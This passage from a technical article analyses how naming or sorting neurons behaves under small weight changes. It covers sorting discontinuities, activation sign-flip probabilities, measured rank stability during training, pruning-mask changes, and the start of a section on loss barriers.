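balls. Without sorting, the exponent is dn. Sorting by the first weight does nothing to restrict the other d − 1 weights when the first weights are nearly equal, so the number still grows exponentially with n. If order is ignored altogether, it grows only polynomially for fixed ε and d. With three weights per vector and a radius of 1/4, their formulas give:

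| | 10 vectors | 100 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 1.1 billion | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Dictionary order (at least) | 2.1 million | 3 × 10⁶⁰ |
| Order ignored (at most) | 19,448 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |

The contrast is much smaller for real neurons, which have thousands of weights rather than three. With the same radius, unsorted layers of 4,096 neurons with 4,096 weights each need about 2 to the power 16.8 million balls. Ignoring order lowers that exponent by about 43,250, and dictionary order lowers it by at most 4,095. Dictionary order therefore still achieves less than a tenth of the reduction that ignoring order does, but in a layer this wide, even the larger reduction is a small fraction of the exponent.

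A sorting rule can work much better than dictionary order and still be discontinuous. Sverdlov and colleagues also analyse the Hilbert curve, a line that fills a cube so that nearby points on the line are also nearby in the cube. Sorting points by their position along the curve keeps the growth polynomial in n. They trained a simple network to classify 3D shapes from lists of points. It reached 44.1% accuracy on unsorted points, 69.2% with dictionary order and 74.2% with the Hilbert order, compared with 75.5% for a model that ignores order by design.

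They also sorted the hidden neurons of real networks. Each small network encoded one image, and a second network had to classify the image from the first network's weights. On handwritten digits, dictionary sorting raised the accuracy from 16% to 31%, while an architecture built to ignore neuron order reached 87%. On pictures of clothing, the corresponding figures were 14%, 40% and 66%. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the jumps, because the order-ignoring architecture also differs from the simple classifier in other ways.

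### Averaging over several orderings

Dym and colleagues propose restoring continuity with a "weighted frame", which uses several orderings instead of one. Each ordering has a weight that shrinks to zero as that ordering approaches a tie. When an ordering jumps, its weight is zero, so the jump doesn't affect the result.

In their construction, each ordering sorts the vectors by their components along a fixed direction. Each ordering's share is proportional to the smallest gap between any two of those components, and the shares add up to 1. For P and Q, two orderings are enough, one by first weight and one by second weight, both ascending. At 91° the first weights are nearly tied, so the ordering by first weight, which has just switched to putting P first, counts for only 1.7%. The ordering by second weight puts Q first and counts for 98.3%. At 135° each counts for half, and at 180° the ordering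 by first weight counts for everything, so first place passes smoothly from Q to P.

But at 135°, neither neuron can be singled out as the first. Averaging the two candidates gives (0, 0), which matches neither of them. This doesn't matter for a network that only has to produce a stable output from an unordered set, because it can process each ordering separately and average the results. But a researcher who wants to refer to "neuron 1" in a paper would have two candidates, each with a percentage, instead of a single neuron.

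The number of orderings in the average also grows with the size of the layer. For n distinct vectors with d entries, (n − 1)d directions suffice, which is about 16.8 million for 4,096 neurons with 4,096 weights each. An average that weights its orderings equally works only if it covers all n! of them. If the frame also has to handle identical vectors, the bound rises to roughly n^(2(d − 1)), which is moderate only when d is much smaller than n.

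Sampling a few orderings at random takes less computation. Dym and colleagues turned handwritten digits into sets of 100 points in the plane and trained a network to recognise them. Sorting the points from left to right gave 85.6% accuracy. Their two weighted frames gave about 75% with one sampled ordering per test image and about 88.5% with 25, so continuity raised accuracy by about three percentage points but took 25 times the computation.

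### What the theorem leaves open

Even if a sorting rule must jump somewhere, the jumps could all lie at weights that real networks never reach. Sanchez, Mihajlovic and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Lexican* for a method that uses dictionary ordering to put 3D point clouds, such as molecules, into a standard orientation and order. Sorting jumps at ties, which have measure zero, so a point cloud drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing exactly on one. They saw no jumps in 64,000 trials when they perturbed molecules by 10⁻⁸. However, their continuity theorem uses a distance that ignores the order of the points, so it doesn't establish whether each point keeps its place in the list.

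The measure-zero argument also applies to sorted neurons. If no two keys are equal, the order stays the same under any change that moves every key by less than half the smallest gap. But that gap is tiny in a wide layer. By the flip formula, a random change of 10⁻⁸ of the spread inverts only about 0.03 pairs on average in a layer of 4,096 neurons, compared with the earlier figure of 2,670 for a change of a thousandth of the spread. A test with very small perturbations can therefore find no inversions in a ranking that a realistic weight change would scramble.

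The theorem also assumes a rule that works for every possible layer. A rule for layers close to one reference checkpoint can be continuous, such as one that gives each neuron the name of the nearest neuron in the reference. The names stay the same as long as every neuron has moved less than half the distance between the two closest reference neurons. At unit length, A and B are tied by first weight, but their incoming weights and biases are about 2.2 apart, so each could move by up to about 1.1 and keep its name, whereas a change of 0.002 was enough to swap their ranks. The rule still jumps when neurons move farther. In the half turn of P and Q, with the starting position as the reference, it switches their names at 90°, where each is equally far from both reference neurons.

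## How activation signs flip near a neuron's boundary

A small weight change can flip the sign of a neuron's pre-activation for particular inputs, switching the neuron on or off. No naming rule prevents these flips. Unlike jumps in a sorted list, which only change a neuron's label, they change its behaviour, though usually only slightly.

### When a sign flips

Suppose training adds a small vector δ to a neuron's incoming weights and a small number β to its bias. On a fixed input x, the pre-activation goes from z to z + Δz, where

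$$\Delta z = \delta \cdot x + \beta$$

A weight change flips the sign of the pre-activation z when the resulting change in z, Δz, has the opposite sign to z and a larger absolute value.

Neuron A from the two-neuron layer has incoming weights (3, 4) and bias −5. At the input (1, 0.51), its pre-activation is 0.04. If the first weight falls from 3 to 2.95, the pre-activation drops to −0.01 and A switches off. At (2, 1), the same change only lowers the pre-activation from 5 to 4.9.

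Geometrically, a weight change flips the sign if it moves the boundary past the input. An input's distance from the boundary is |z|/‖w‖, so (1, 0.51) is 0.008 away from A's boundary and (2, 1) is 1 away. Unlike z, this distance stays the same when the neuron's weights and bias are multiplied by the same factor. Changing only the bias shifts the whole boundary by the same distance, while turning the weight vector rotates the boundary, which moves it furthest at distant inputs. For example, A's pre-activation is 0.04 at both (1, 0.51) and (20, −13.74), but lowering the first weight by 0.05 lowers it by 0.05 at the first input and by 1 at the second.

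For any one input, a small enough weight change flips no activation signs. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Regime Change Hypothesis* for ReLU networks of any depth, except on a set of weight and input combinations with zero volume. But the change may have to be tiny. If a neuron's pre-activations are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, the closest of a million inputs typically has a pre-activation only about 0.000001s from zero. The guarantee covers much smaller changes than training makes.

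### How likely a flip is

Suppose that, across inputs, the pre-activations before and after the change are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation r. Divide each by its standard deviation. The old value is then a standard normal number u, and the new one can be written as ru + √(1 − r²)·v, where v is another standard normal number, independent of u. The wedge argument for pairs of sort keys then applies again, except that the lines on which the old and new values are zero cross at the angle arccos(r). So

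$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

If the change adds independent noise whose standard deviation is ε times that of the pre-activation, then r = 1/√(1 + ε²) and arccos(r) = arctan(ε), which is close to ε when ε is small. With ε = 0.001, the sign flips on about 318 inputs per million.

Sign flips are rare for one neuron but not for a whole layer. In a layer of 4,096 such neurons, an average of 1.3 flip per input. If the neurons flip independently, about 27% of inputs keep the same set of active neurons.

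Converting normally distributed weights from float32 to bfloat16 introduces rounding errors of about 0.0016 of the typical weight. If these errors are independent, they add relative noise of the same size to the pre-activations, which flips about 500 signs per million.

The formula can also be read in terms of angles. Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, apply it to two inputs and one random neuron. The neuron gives the two inputs different signs with probability φ/π, where φ is the angle between the inputs after one coordinate is added to each for the bias. Similarly, if a neuron has no bias and the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, turning its weight vector by an angle φ flips its sign on a share φ/π of inputs. A one-degree turn flips 0.56% of them, and a 90-degree turn flips half, as often as two unrelated neurons would disagree.

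### Neurons that rarely fire

Most neurons don't fire on exactly half of their inputs. As with sort keys, there is a more general formula for small changes, which doesn't need a normal distribution:

$$P(\text{flip}) \approx f(0)\cdot E|\Delta z|$$

Here f(0) is the probability density of the pre-activations at the boundary, and E|Δz| is the average size of the change there. *When Learning Rates Go Wrong* (Fernández-Hernández, Dolz and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this formula for one training step. In that version, Δz is proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate doubles the number of flips.

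Their proof has a gap because it fixes both the weights and the input, which makes the pre-activation a single number with no density. The formula does hold if the input is drawn at random and E|Δz| is averaged over inputs near the boundary, which is how this section uses it.

A neuron that fires only when its weighted sum is more than three standard deviations above the mean has far fewer inputs near its boundary than a neuron that fires half the time, so it flips less often. But far fewer inputs activate it, so each flip affects a larger share of them. The table uses independent noise with ε = 0.001.

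| Fires above | Active inputs per million | Flips per million | Share of active inputs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | 500,000 | 318 | 0.032% |
| 1 standard deviation | 158,700 | 193 | 0.061% |
| 2 standard deviations | 22,750 | 43 | 0.095% |
| 3 standard deviations | 1,350 | 3.5 | 0.13% |

About half of the flips switch the neuron off, so the neuron with a threshold of three standard deviations loses about 1.8 of its 1,350 active inputs and gains about as many new ones. The share it loses is about four times as large as for the neuron that fires half the time, even though its total number of flips is 90 times smaller.

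These figures assume that the density of pre-activations is nearly constant across the width of the noise. This approximation starts to fail at ε = 0.1. The formula predicts that the rare neuron loses 13% of its active inputs and gains the same number of new ones, but a fuller calculation gives a loss of about 11% and a gain of about 16%. The gain is larger because more inputs lie just below the threshold than just above it.

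The assumption of a normal distribution matters more for a neuron that rarely fires than for one that fires half the time. A neuron that detects one specific thing may have a strongly positive pre-activation when that thing is present and a strongly negative one otherwise. Few inputs then lie near its boundary, so it loses almost none of its active inputs after a small weight change, even if it rarely fires. A rare neuron is fragile when it has many borderline inputs relative to its active ones.

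### What jumps and what doesn't

When the pre-activation's sign flips, a binary record of whether the neuron is active switches between 0 and 1. The ReLU output changes continuously, since it is zero at the boundary and never changes by more than the pre-activation does. In the example above, A's output at (1, 0.51) falls from 0.04 to 0.

The slope of ReLU does jump, from 0 to 1. An input affects the gradient of a neuron's incoming weights only while the neuron is active on it, so a flip can start or stop that input's influence on training. Li, Zhou and Yan (2026), in *Branch Geometry and Finite-Radius Sensitivity of Hard-ReLU Training*, give an example with a single trained parameter p and the loss

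$$L(p) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p-4)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{ReLU}(p)+3)^2$$

Two gradient descent runs start from values about 0.003 apart, with a learning rate of 1/204. The ReLU switches on at step 72 in one run and at step 73 in the other. Near the boundary, p moves by about 0.02 per step while the ReLU is off but only 0.005 once it is on. The run that was 0.002 behind takes one more step with the ReLU off, which puts it about 0.013 ahead. The outputs of the two ReLUs hardly differ at the crossing, so nearly all of this change comes from the gradient.

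### From flips to activation statistics

Kutomanov points out that a neuron's activation region moves continuously with its weights. Averages over a smooth distribution of inputs therefore change smoothly. On a finite sample, the change in firing frequency depends on the net number of flips. If the neuron switches on for 160 inputs and off for 158, it fires on only two more inputs than before.

With independent noise, most flips cancel. Of the 318 flips per million inputs, roughly half turn the neuron on and half turn it off. The two counts typically differ by about 18, so the firing frequency changes by about 0.00002. Raising the neuron's bias by 0.001s flips a similar number of inputs, 399 per million, but all of these flips turn the neuron on, so the firing frequency rises by 0.0004, about twenty times as much.

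Fernández-Hernández and colleagues make the same point about net flips, and their experiments show that one-sided flips can leave neurons firing on almost all inputs or almost none. They trained small networks to play simple games by reinforcement learning at 13 learning rates. At the highest rates, many neurons in the network that estimated future reward ended up in this state. The researchers also tried to predict, early in training, which runs would finish in the top 20%. In all three comparisons they report at similar recall, selecting runs by how evenly neurons divided the inputs had higher precision than selecting by flip rate (58% against 42%, 64% against 18%, and 47% against 45%). Some of these selections contained only a dozen or so runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

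Mean activation is even less sensitive to flips. Raising the bias by 0.001s raises the mean activation of a neuron that fires half the time by about 0.0005s, and the inputs that cross the boundary contribute only about 0.0000002s of that increase.

Sign flips alone don't substantially reorder a ranking of neurons. Two neurons that each fire on about 500,000 of a million inputs, with counts that differ by several hundred, will almost certainly keep their order under independent noise with ε = 0.001. Neurons can swap places only if their counts were already nearly tied, and the same is true of mean activations.

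A neuron's list of top-activating examples can change when two inputs have nearly equal activations. Sign flips don't affect these inputs because they are usually far from the boundary. For a neuron with normally distributed pre-activations, the 20th and 21st highest values out of a million are about 0.012s apart on average. With ε = 0.001, the top 20 has about a one in twenty chance of changing. The highest value is typically about 0.2s above the second, so the first example is even less likely to change. Near-duplicate texts often have nearly equal activations, but a weight change moves those activations together, and swapping the texts would hardly change the neuron's description.

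The exception is a ReLU neuron that fires on fewer inputs than the list has places. A neuron with a threshold of 4.5 standard deviations fires on only about three inputs in a million. The other 17 places in its top 20 go to inputs tied at zero, chosen by how the program breaks ties. If one more input crosses the boundary, it takes fourth place. It is safer to leave inactive inputs off such a list.

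### Changes passed on from earlier layers

A neuron in a later layer can flip even if its own weights stay fixed, because its inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons. Suppose a second-layer neuron C takes input from neurons A and B with weights 2 and −2 and has no bias. At the input (2, 1.34), A's output is 6.36 and B's is 6.28, so C's pre-activation is 0.16. If A's bias falls from −5 to −5.1, A's output drops to 6.26 and C's pre-activation to −0.04, so C switches off even though A and B are both still far from their own boundaries.

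Writing h for the outputs of the previous layer and v for the neuron's weights on them, the change in a later neuron's pre-activation is approximately

$$\Delta z \approx \delta \cdot h + \beta + v \cdot \Delta h$$

The last term is the noise passed on from earlier layers. If every layer adds independent noise of relative size ε and passes on earlier noise without amplifying or damping it, the total after L layers is ε√L. Neurons in layer 16 would then flip four times as often as neurons in layer 1. This is only a baseline, since real networks can amplify or damp noise. But because changes in earlier layers also affect a neuron, comparing only its own weights can miss a change in what it does.

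A neuron's boundary is a flat hyperplane in the space of its own inputs, but if the neuron is in a later layer, its boundary can bend in the space of the network's inputs where an earlier neuron switches on or off. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues, 2025) explains that only first-layer boundaries run straight across the network's input space, and crossing one of them flips one neuron. The paper also reports neighbouring regions that differ in more than one neuron, in a network built by hand to have a very jagged decision boundary.

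### The bound of Du and colleagues

Much of this analysis comes from attempts to prove that gradient descent can train a neural network. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known version. It credits Li and Liang (2018) with the observation it relies on, that most activation signs don't change while a very wide network trains.

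Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons without biases. The incoming weights start as independent standard normal numbers, and every input has length 1, so each pre-activation starts out standard normal too. If training moves a neuron's weight vector by at most R, the pre-activation on any input changes by at most R. The sign can therefore flip only if the pre-activation started within R of zero, and

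$$P(\text{flip}) \le P(|z| < R) \le \frac{2R}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.8R$$

The second part of the argument limits R. In a wide network, each neuron contributes only a small part of the fit to the data, so each one has to move less. Du and colleagues show that R is at most proportional to 1/√m, and the largest possible share of flipped signs shrinks at the same rate. With nearly all signs fixed, the network behaves almost like a linear model in its weights, and the training error falls exponentially to zero.

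The bound is a worst case because it counts every neuron that could flip if its weights moved by R in the least favourable direction. If the weights move by R in a random direction, the pre-activation changes by only about R/√d, where d is the number of inputs to the neuron. With d = 1,000, the bound is about 80 times the flip probability for a random move. But training doesn't move weights in random directions. In this network, each neuron's gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the flip probability for those inputs should lie between the random-move value and the bound.

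The required width is also unrealistic. It grows with at least the sixth power of the number of training examples, which for 1,000 examples is already 10¹⁸ before any other factors. In experiments with 1,000 random points, Du and colleagues trained networks much narrower than the proof requires, and the share of flipped signs still fell as the networks got wider.

### Flips measured during training

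Chaudhari and Moura provide the clearest counts of sign flips. They trained only the biases of a one-hidden-layer network for 3,000 steps, then compared each neuron's sign on each training input with its sign at the start.

| Neurons in the layer | Flipped signs per input | Share flipped | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 57 | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| 4,096 | 117 | 2.9% | 2.1% |
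| 16,384 | 231 | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The last column shows how much the trained network's test predictions differ from those of a model in which every sign stays as it was at the start. This difference is given relative to how much training changed the fixed-sign model's predictions.

Making the layer 64 times wider multiplies the number of flips by about seven and divides the share of signs that flip by about nine. Both are close to the factor of eight that the square-root argument gives. To flip as many signs as training did, independent noise would need a relative size of about 0.41 in the narrowest network and about 0.04 in the widest.

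The task had only 30 training inputs of five numbers each, and the network's scaling makes each bias move less as the layer gets wider. Large models in which individual neurons learn new features may not follow the same trend. The counts also compare only the start and end of training, so they leave out neurons that flip and then flip back.

Other researchers count flips during training. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares signs between consecutive passes through the training data and finds some instability in an ordinary ReLU network. Pérez-Corral and colleagues tracked flips at every training step in fully connected networks, image networks and the ReLU layers of transformers. The flips died down about three times earlier than the weight updates did. By the formula for the flip probability, either fewer inputs remained near the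 boundaries or the later updates moved those inputs' pre-activations less.

This result suggests that a neuron's active set settles well before its weights do. However, the fully connected networks were small, with at most 512 neurons per layer, and all the models were trained without a learning-rate schedule. Lowering the learning rate late in training, as is common for large models, would reduce both weight updates and flips, which could change the gap between them.

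Flips don't always die out, though. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, study a network with two ReLU neurons that share a bias b:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx + b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-wx + b) + g$$

The network has to separate the point 0 from the points −1 and 1. At the point 0, both neurons have pre-activation b, so both are on when b is positive and off otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues prove that b converges to exactly zero when training succeeds, so the point 0 ends up on both neurons' boundaries.

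The formulas also show why the flips continue. While b is negative, only the outer points affect it, and they push it up by about 2/t at step t. Once b is positive, the middle point pushes back harder, and b falls by about 4/t per step. These steps shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so b must keep crossing zero. Both neurons switch on and off forever while their outputs at the point 0, and the loss, shrink towards zero. Their weights, relative to their size, still converge to a fixed direction, so someone who counted only flips would wrongly conclude that the neurons never settled.

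### GELU and gated neurons

*Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) suggests that analysis of on-off patterns may carry over from ReLU to smooth functions such as GELU. The flip probability carries over because it depends only on the pre-activation. But a flip matters less with GELU because the slope changes gradually. Between pre-activations of −0.001 and 0.001, the slope of ReLU goes from 0 to 1, while that of GELU goes from 0.4992 to 0.5008. A GELU neuron with a negative pre-activation also has a small negative output and still learns from that input, so calling it "off" is the researcher's choice.

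In the gated neurons of Llama-type models, SiLU has the same sign as its input, so the output is positive when the gate and linear-branch pre-activations have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. The output changes sign whenever exactly one pre-activation does. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, and each gets independent noise with ε = 0.001, this happens on about 637 inputs per million, twice as often as for a single pre-activation. The output passes smoothly through zero when it changes sign.

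"Firing" is also less clearly defined for a gated neuron. One researcher might count the inputs with a positive gate, and another those with a positive output. If the two pre-activations are independent with mean zero, both researchers would report a firing frequency of 50% but disagree on half of the inputs. A reported firing frequency for a gated neuron therefore needs a stated definition, and comparing two checkpoints requires using the same definition for both.

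Researchers could also count a neuron as active only when its output exceeds a cutoff such as 0.1. The flip formula still works if they replace f(0) with the density of outputs at the cutoff and Δz with the change in output. But if they also set all smaller outputs to zero, the recorded activation jumps by 0.1 whenever the output crosses the cutoff. ReLU has no such jump because its cutoff is zero. The flip counts above come from measurements of ReLU neurons, so for gated layers they are predictions that still need testing.

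## How much neuron orderings change in real training

The pair-flip formula can predict how many neurons swap ranks only if we know how far the sort keys move compared with their spread. Laurent and colleagues measured the reordering directly by sorting the neurons of two image classifiers repeatedly during training and comparing each order with the next.

### Two networks, sorted at every step

The smaller classifier was OptuNet, the 392-parameter network mentioned earlier, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The larger one was ResNet-18, a standard network with about 11 million parameters, trained to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-100. Both are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image. In these networks, the counterpart of a neuron is a channel, which is one set of these grids and the output it produces.

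At each step, the researchers ranked the neurons in every layer by their largest weight and computed Kendall's tau between that ranking and the previous step's. They averaged tau over the layers and over several training runs. The learning rate dropped twice in each run.

| | OptuNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 60 epochs | 75 epochs |
| Updates per epoch | 938 | 391 |
| Learning rate | 0.04, then 0.02 from epoch 15 and 0.01 from epoch 30 | 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 25 and 0.001 from epoch 50 |
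| Momentum | None mentioned | 0.9 |
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Range of the plotted tau axis | 0.80 to 1 | 0.40 to 1 |

In OptuNet, the neuron order rarely changed. The changes clustered around a few moments in training, and neurons almost never swapped in the last phase. In ResNet-18, the order changed a lot while the learning rate was high but showed no particular sign of changing near the end.

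The results are plotted as curves, so the axis range is the best guide to how large the changes were. A tau of 0.80 means that 10% of pairs changed order, and a tau of 0.40 means that 30% did. Tau presumably stayed above these values.

It's hard to conclude more than that, because Laurent and colleagues don't specify whether a "step" is one update or one epoch (a full pass through the training data). They also correlate "permutations", which could mean either the neurons' ranks or the sorted lists of neuron indices. Suppose the sorted order of three neurons goes from (1, 3, 2) to (3, 1, 2). Tau between the ranks is 1/3, because only neurons 1 and 3 have swapped. Tau between the lists of indices is −1, because every pair of entries has reversed its order. Ranks are the better choice for anyone repeating the measurement. The trend over training doesn't depend on this choice, since both versions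 of tau equal 1 when nothing changes.

### The effect of the learning rate

Laurent and colleagues attribute the difference between the two networks to ResNet-18 having more degrees of freedom. But by the pair-flip formula, having more neurons in a layer doesn't in itself lower tau.

Another possible explanation is the difference in training settings. At ResNet-18's first learning rate, weight decay removes about 0.05% of each weight per update, including the tenfold increase from momentum of 0.9. That adds up to 18% over the 391 updates of an epoch, compared with about 0.75% per epoch for OptuNet. If gradient updates replace what weight decay removes, ResNet-18's weights turn over more than twenty times as fast per epoch, regardless of network size.

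The same calculation roughly predicts how tau should change with the learning rate. If the sort key is a single weight, and the replaced part of that weight is unrelated to its old value, then the weight's values in successive epochs have a correlation of 0.82, and the flip probability is arccos(0.82)/π, or about 19%. If the gradients stay the same size, reducing the learning rate by a factor of ten reduces the noise per epoch by the same factor.

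| Learning rate | Estimated tau, one epoch apart | Swaps per neuron in a layer of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.996 | 1.1 |

These are estimates rather than measurements. Real gradients also pull weights back towards useful values, which would slow the turnover. The same reasoning gives a tau of at least 0.98 between one update and the next at the highest rate.

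ResNet-18's widest layers have 512 neurons. The tau in the last row would look like perfect stability on an axis from 0.40 to 1, even though some swaps remain.

A lower learning rate makes swaps slower but doesn't make near-ties rarer, so two neurons with nearly equal keys could still swap after more training or a later rise in the rate. Neither network kept a high learning rate until the end of training, so the curves can't fully separate the effect of the learning rate from that of a falling loss, which shrinks the gradients. The best evidence that the rate itself matters is that the ordering changes in ResNet-18 were concentrated in the phases with a high rate.

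### Reordering without any exchange of neurons

Laurent and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether a network "tends to permute" during training. The sorted order would change if two neurons exchanged their weights, but a small weight change can also reorder neurons whose sort keys are nearly tied. A drop in tau alone is therefore evidence that labels changed, but not that neurons traded roles.

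They make a similar point about OptuNet, where they attribute the unstable moments to sorting by the largest weight. They tried other statistics of the weights, but the largest weight still seemed the most stable. That is surprising, because for random weights, the largest weight was about three times as sensitive to noise as the first weight. Training might explain the difference if it makes a few weights in some neurons unusually large, which would spread out the sorting keys. They also may not have tried the first weight, since they don't list the alternatives. They do sort by it elsewhere to remove permutation symmetry from trained networks.

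OptuNet's layers are also small, so each swap has a large effect on tau. In a layer of eight neurons, one swapped pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.93, compared with a drop of 0.000015 in a layer of 512. A dip in OptuNet's curve could therefore come from very few swaps.

Comparing only successive orders can also miss small changes that add up. Suppose each comparison has a tau of 0.994, which corresponds to noise of a hundredth of the keys' spread. If the keys move like a random walk, 10,000 such steps produce noise as large as the original spread, and tau between the first and last orders is only 0.5. But if the keys jitter around fixed values, the first and last orders are as similar as any two successive orders. The successive taus are the same in both cases, so it's worth comparing distant checkpoints too.

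*LOFT* (2022) compares the ranking of filters, and hence of neurons, at every pair of epochs for a WideResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. The ranking changed rapidly for about 15 epochs, was mostly settled between epochs 15 and 60, and was stable from about epoch 60. The rankings from late epochs resemble one another even when the epochs are far apart, which suggests that any remaining change is jitter rather than slow drift. However, the comparison is a colour map, so small differences would be hard to see.

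### Ranking weights within a neuron

Qiu and Suda (2020), in *Train-by-Reconnect*, ranked the incoming weights within each neuron, so their results don't directly give the order of the neurons. After each iteration, they counted how many places each weight had moved in its neuron's ranking, then averaged these counts over the first weight matrix.

Qiu and Suda trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons to classify MNIST digits. With plain gradient descent, the changes in neuron ordering looked random, especially at the initial learning rate of 0.1. With Adam, the changes followed more of a trend, which Qiu and Suda attribute to Adam's use of earlier gradients. Adding a penalty on large weights to Adam produced more and larger changes because the weights ended up closer together.

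The last result should also apply to rankings of neurons. Shrinking every key by the same factor preserves their order but narrows the gaps between them. Adam divides its updates by the recent size of the gradients, so they don't necessarily shrink with the weights. An update of the same size can therefore move a key past more of its neighbours.

They also sorted the weights within each neuron of VGG16, an older image classifier, and plotted the sorted lists on top of each other. In one layer, all 4,096 lists nearly coincided. A neuron's norm and largest weight depend only on its sorted list, so these neurons are nearly tied on both keys. This directly supports the earlier suspicion that such keys cluster in trained networks, although the plots are too coarse to show small differences between neurons.

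A stable ranking may mean little, as shown by an experiment in which networks were trained while each neuron's weights were regularly replaced with a rearrangement of its initial weights. A normal optimiser determined the order of the weights by size, but their values came from the random starting point. On MNIST, a convolutional network trained this way reached a test error of about 0.24%, slightly better than with Adam alone.

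After every replacement, each neuron has exactly the same norm and largest weight as at the start. A ranking by either key would therefore have a tau of 1 throughout training, even though the neurons went from random filters to ones that recognise digits nearly perfectly. So a stable ranking doesn't show that the neurons' functions are stable.

### Lists cut at a threshold

Researchers who prune networks have more data on rankings, because they rank weights or neurons by importance and remove those below a cutoff. They record the result in a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight or neuron they keep and a 0 for each they remove. The mask distance is the share of entries that differ between two masks.

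*Drawing Early-Bird Tickets* (2020) introduced a method that uses this distance to stop training early. According to *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025), the method computes a mask at intervals during training and keeps the most recent masks in a queue. Once the distances between these masks fall below a threshold, it prunes the network and continues with the smaller version. Researchers have applied the method to several kinds of image and graph networks with little or no loss of performance, which suggests that the set of important parts often settles early.

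The mask distance can fall below a threshold while neurons are still changing places in the ranking. In the earlier example of a layer of 4,096 neurons, with noise of a hundredth of the spread and a cut in the middle of the ranking, the average neuron swaps order with 13 others. But only six or seven neurons drop out of the top half, and as many replace them, so the mask distance is about 0.3%, low enough to pass a threshold of 1%.

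Masks change mostly near the cut because a neuron far from it would need an unusually large change to cross. If the noise is normal with standard deviation t, a neuron at distance t from the cut has a 16% chance of crossing it. The chance is 2.3% at 2t and 0.13% at 3t. In this example, the 2.4% of neurons within 3t of the cut account for about 99.9% of the changes.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity*, observed this concentration in transformers. Their method speeds up the feed-forward layers by keeping only two of every four neighbouring weights, chosen by size. They measured how many entries of the mask m change in one update, as a share of all D entries:

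$$r_t = \frac{\|m_t - m_{t-1}\|_1}{D}$$

Hu and colleagues call this the flip rate, though it counts changes in the mask, not the activation sign flips of the previous section. They also divided the weight matrices into blocks of 16 weights and measured the gap between the best and second-best masks for each block. Blocks with a small gap, which they call "dilemma points", were the most likely to switch back and forth between masks.

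When a translation model was trained normally, with masks computed but never applied, its flip rate rose at first and then declined. Applying the masks during training could keep the flip rate much higher, and *S-STE* (2024) cites a rate of 6% per update throughout training. With the masks applied, the translation model scored 24.98 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with 26.15 for normal training. Pushing the unused weights towards zero broke many of the ties and raised the score to as much as 25.94.

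The 6% figure is a poor guide to how stable rankings are in interpretability. In sparse training, a change in the mask changes the network's output and therefore the next gradients, which can push the weights back across the cutoff. A researcher's list of top neurons doesn't affect training. The normally trained model is the relevant comparison. Its ranking became less stable early on, then more stable as training continued, so the first few updates aren't necessarily the least stable part of a run.

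### From these networks to large language models

Some of the pruning work covers transformers. *Early Transformers* (2024) applies the mask distance to vision transformers trained in full and to language models during fine-tuning, comparing masks from consecutive epochs. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022) is more relevant to neuron orderings because it ranks feed-forward neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) by importance coefficients learned during training. It compares masks every twentieth of an epoch and stops only when the distance has been below the threshold five times in a row. The masks for neurons and for heads settled at different times in the same model, and the timing also varied between datasets, so there is no single epoch after which rankings are safe to use.

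Most of these experiments rank by weight size or learned importance. Interpretability researchers often rank neurons by mean activation or firing frequency instead, which also change when earlier layers change. So a stable ranking by weight size is only weak evidence that a ranking by activation is stable.

The learning rate for large language models usually falls late in training, which should make their neurons reorder more slowly than those in the image classifiers. But their layers are wider, so the same tau means more swaps per neuron, and training with AdamW may cluster the neurons' norms, which would make swaps more likely.

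The spacing of the checkpoints may matter even more. Suppose one update moves each key in a layer of 4,096 neurons by 0.0001 of the spread, which gives 0.13 swaps per neuron. If the updates are independent, checkpoints 1,000 updates apart differ by about 4 swaps per neuron. If every update moves a given key in the same direction, they differ by about 130. We can't tell from the results on small networks which case is closer for a large model. But researchers can compute norms and largest weights from saved files without running the model, so measuring tau between the checkpoints they want to compare takes little compute.

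## What happens when two nearly identical copies are trained further

Right after a small weight change, two copies of a network may differ in how a few neurons rank but otherwise behave almost identically. If both copies keep training, the small difference can grow until they compute noticeably different functions. Reordering the neurons doesn't undo this divergence, because it only reverses changes in how the neurons are labeled.

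### Loss barriers

Researchers often test for divergence by mixing the weights of the two networks. For weights θ and θ′, the mixture is θ(α) = (1 − α)θ + αθ′, with α between 0 and 1. The loss barrier is the most by which the mixture's loss L exceeds the same mixture of the two networks' own losses:

$$B = \max_{\alpha}\,\big[\,L(\theta(\alpha)) - (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta) - \alpha\,L(\theta')\,\big]$$

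If B is close to zero, the networks are linearly connected, and researchers say they lie in the same basin, a region of low loss.

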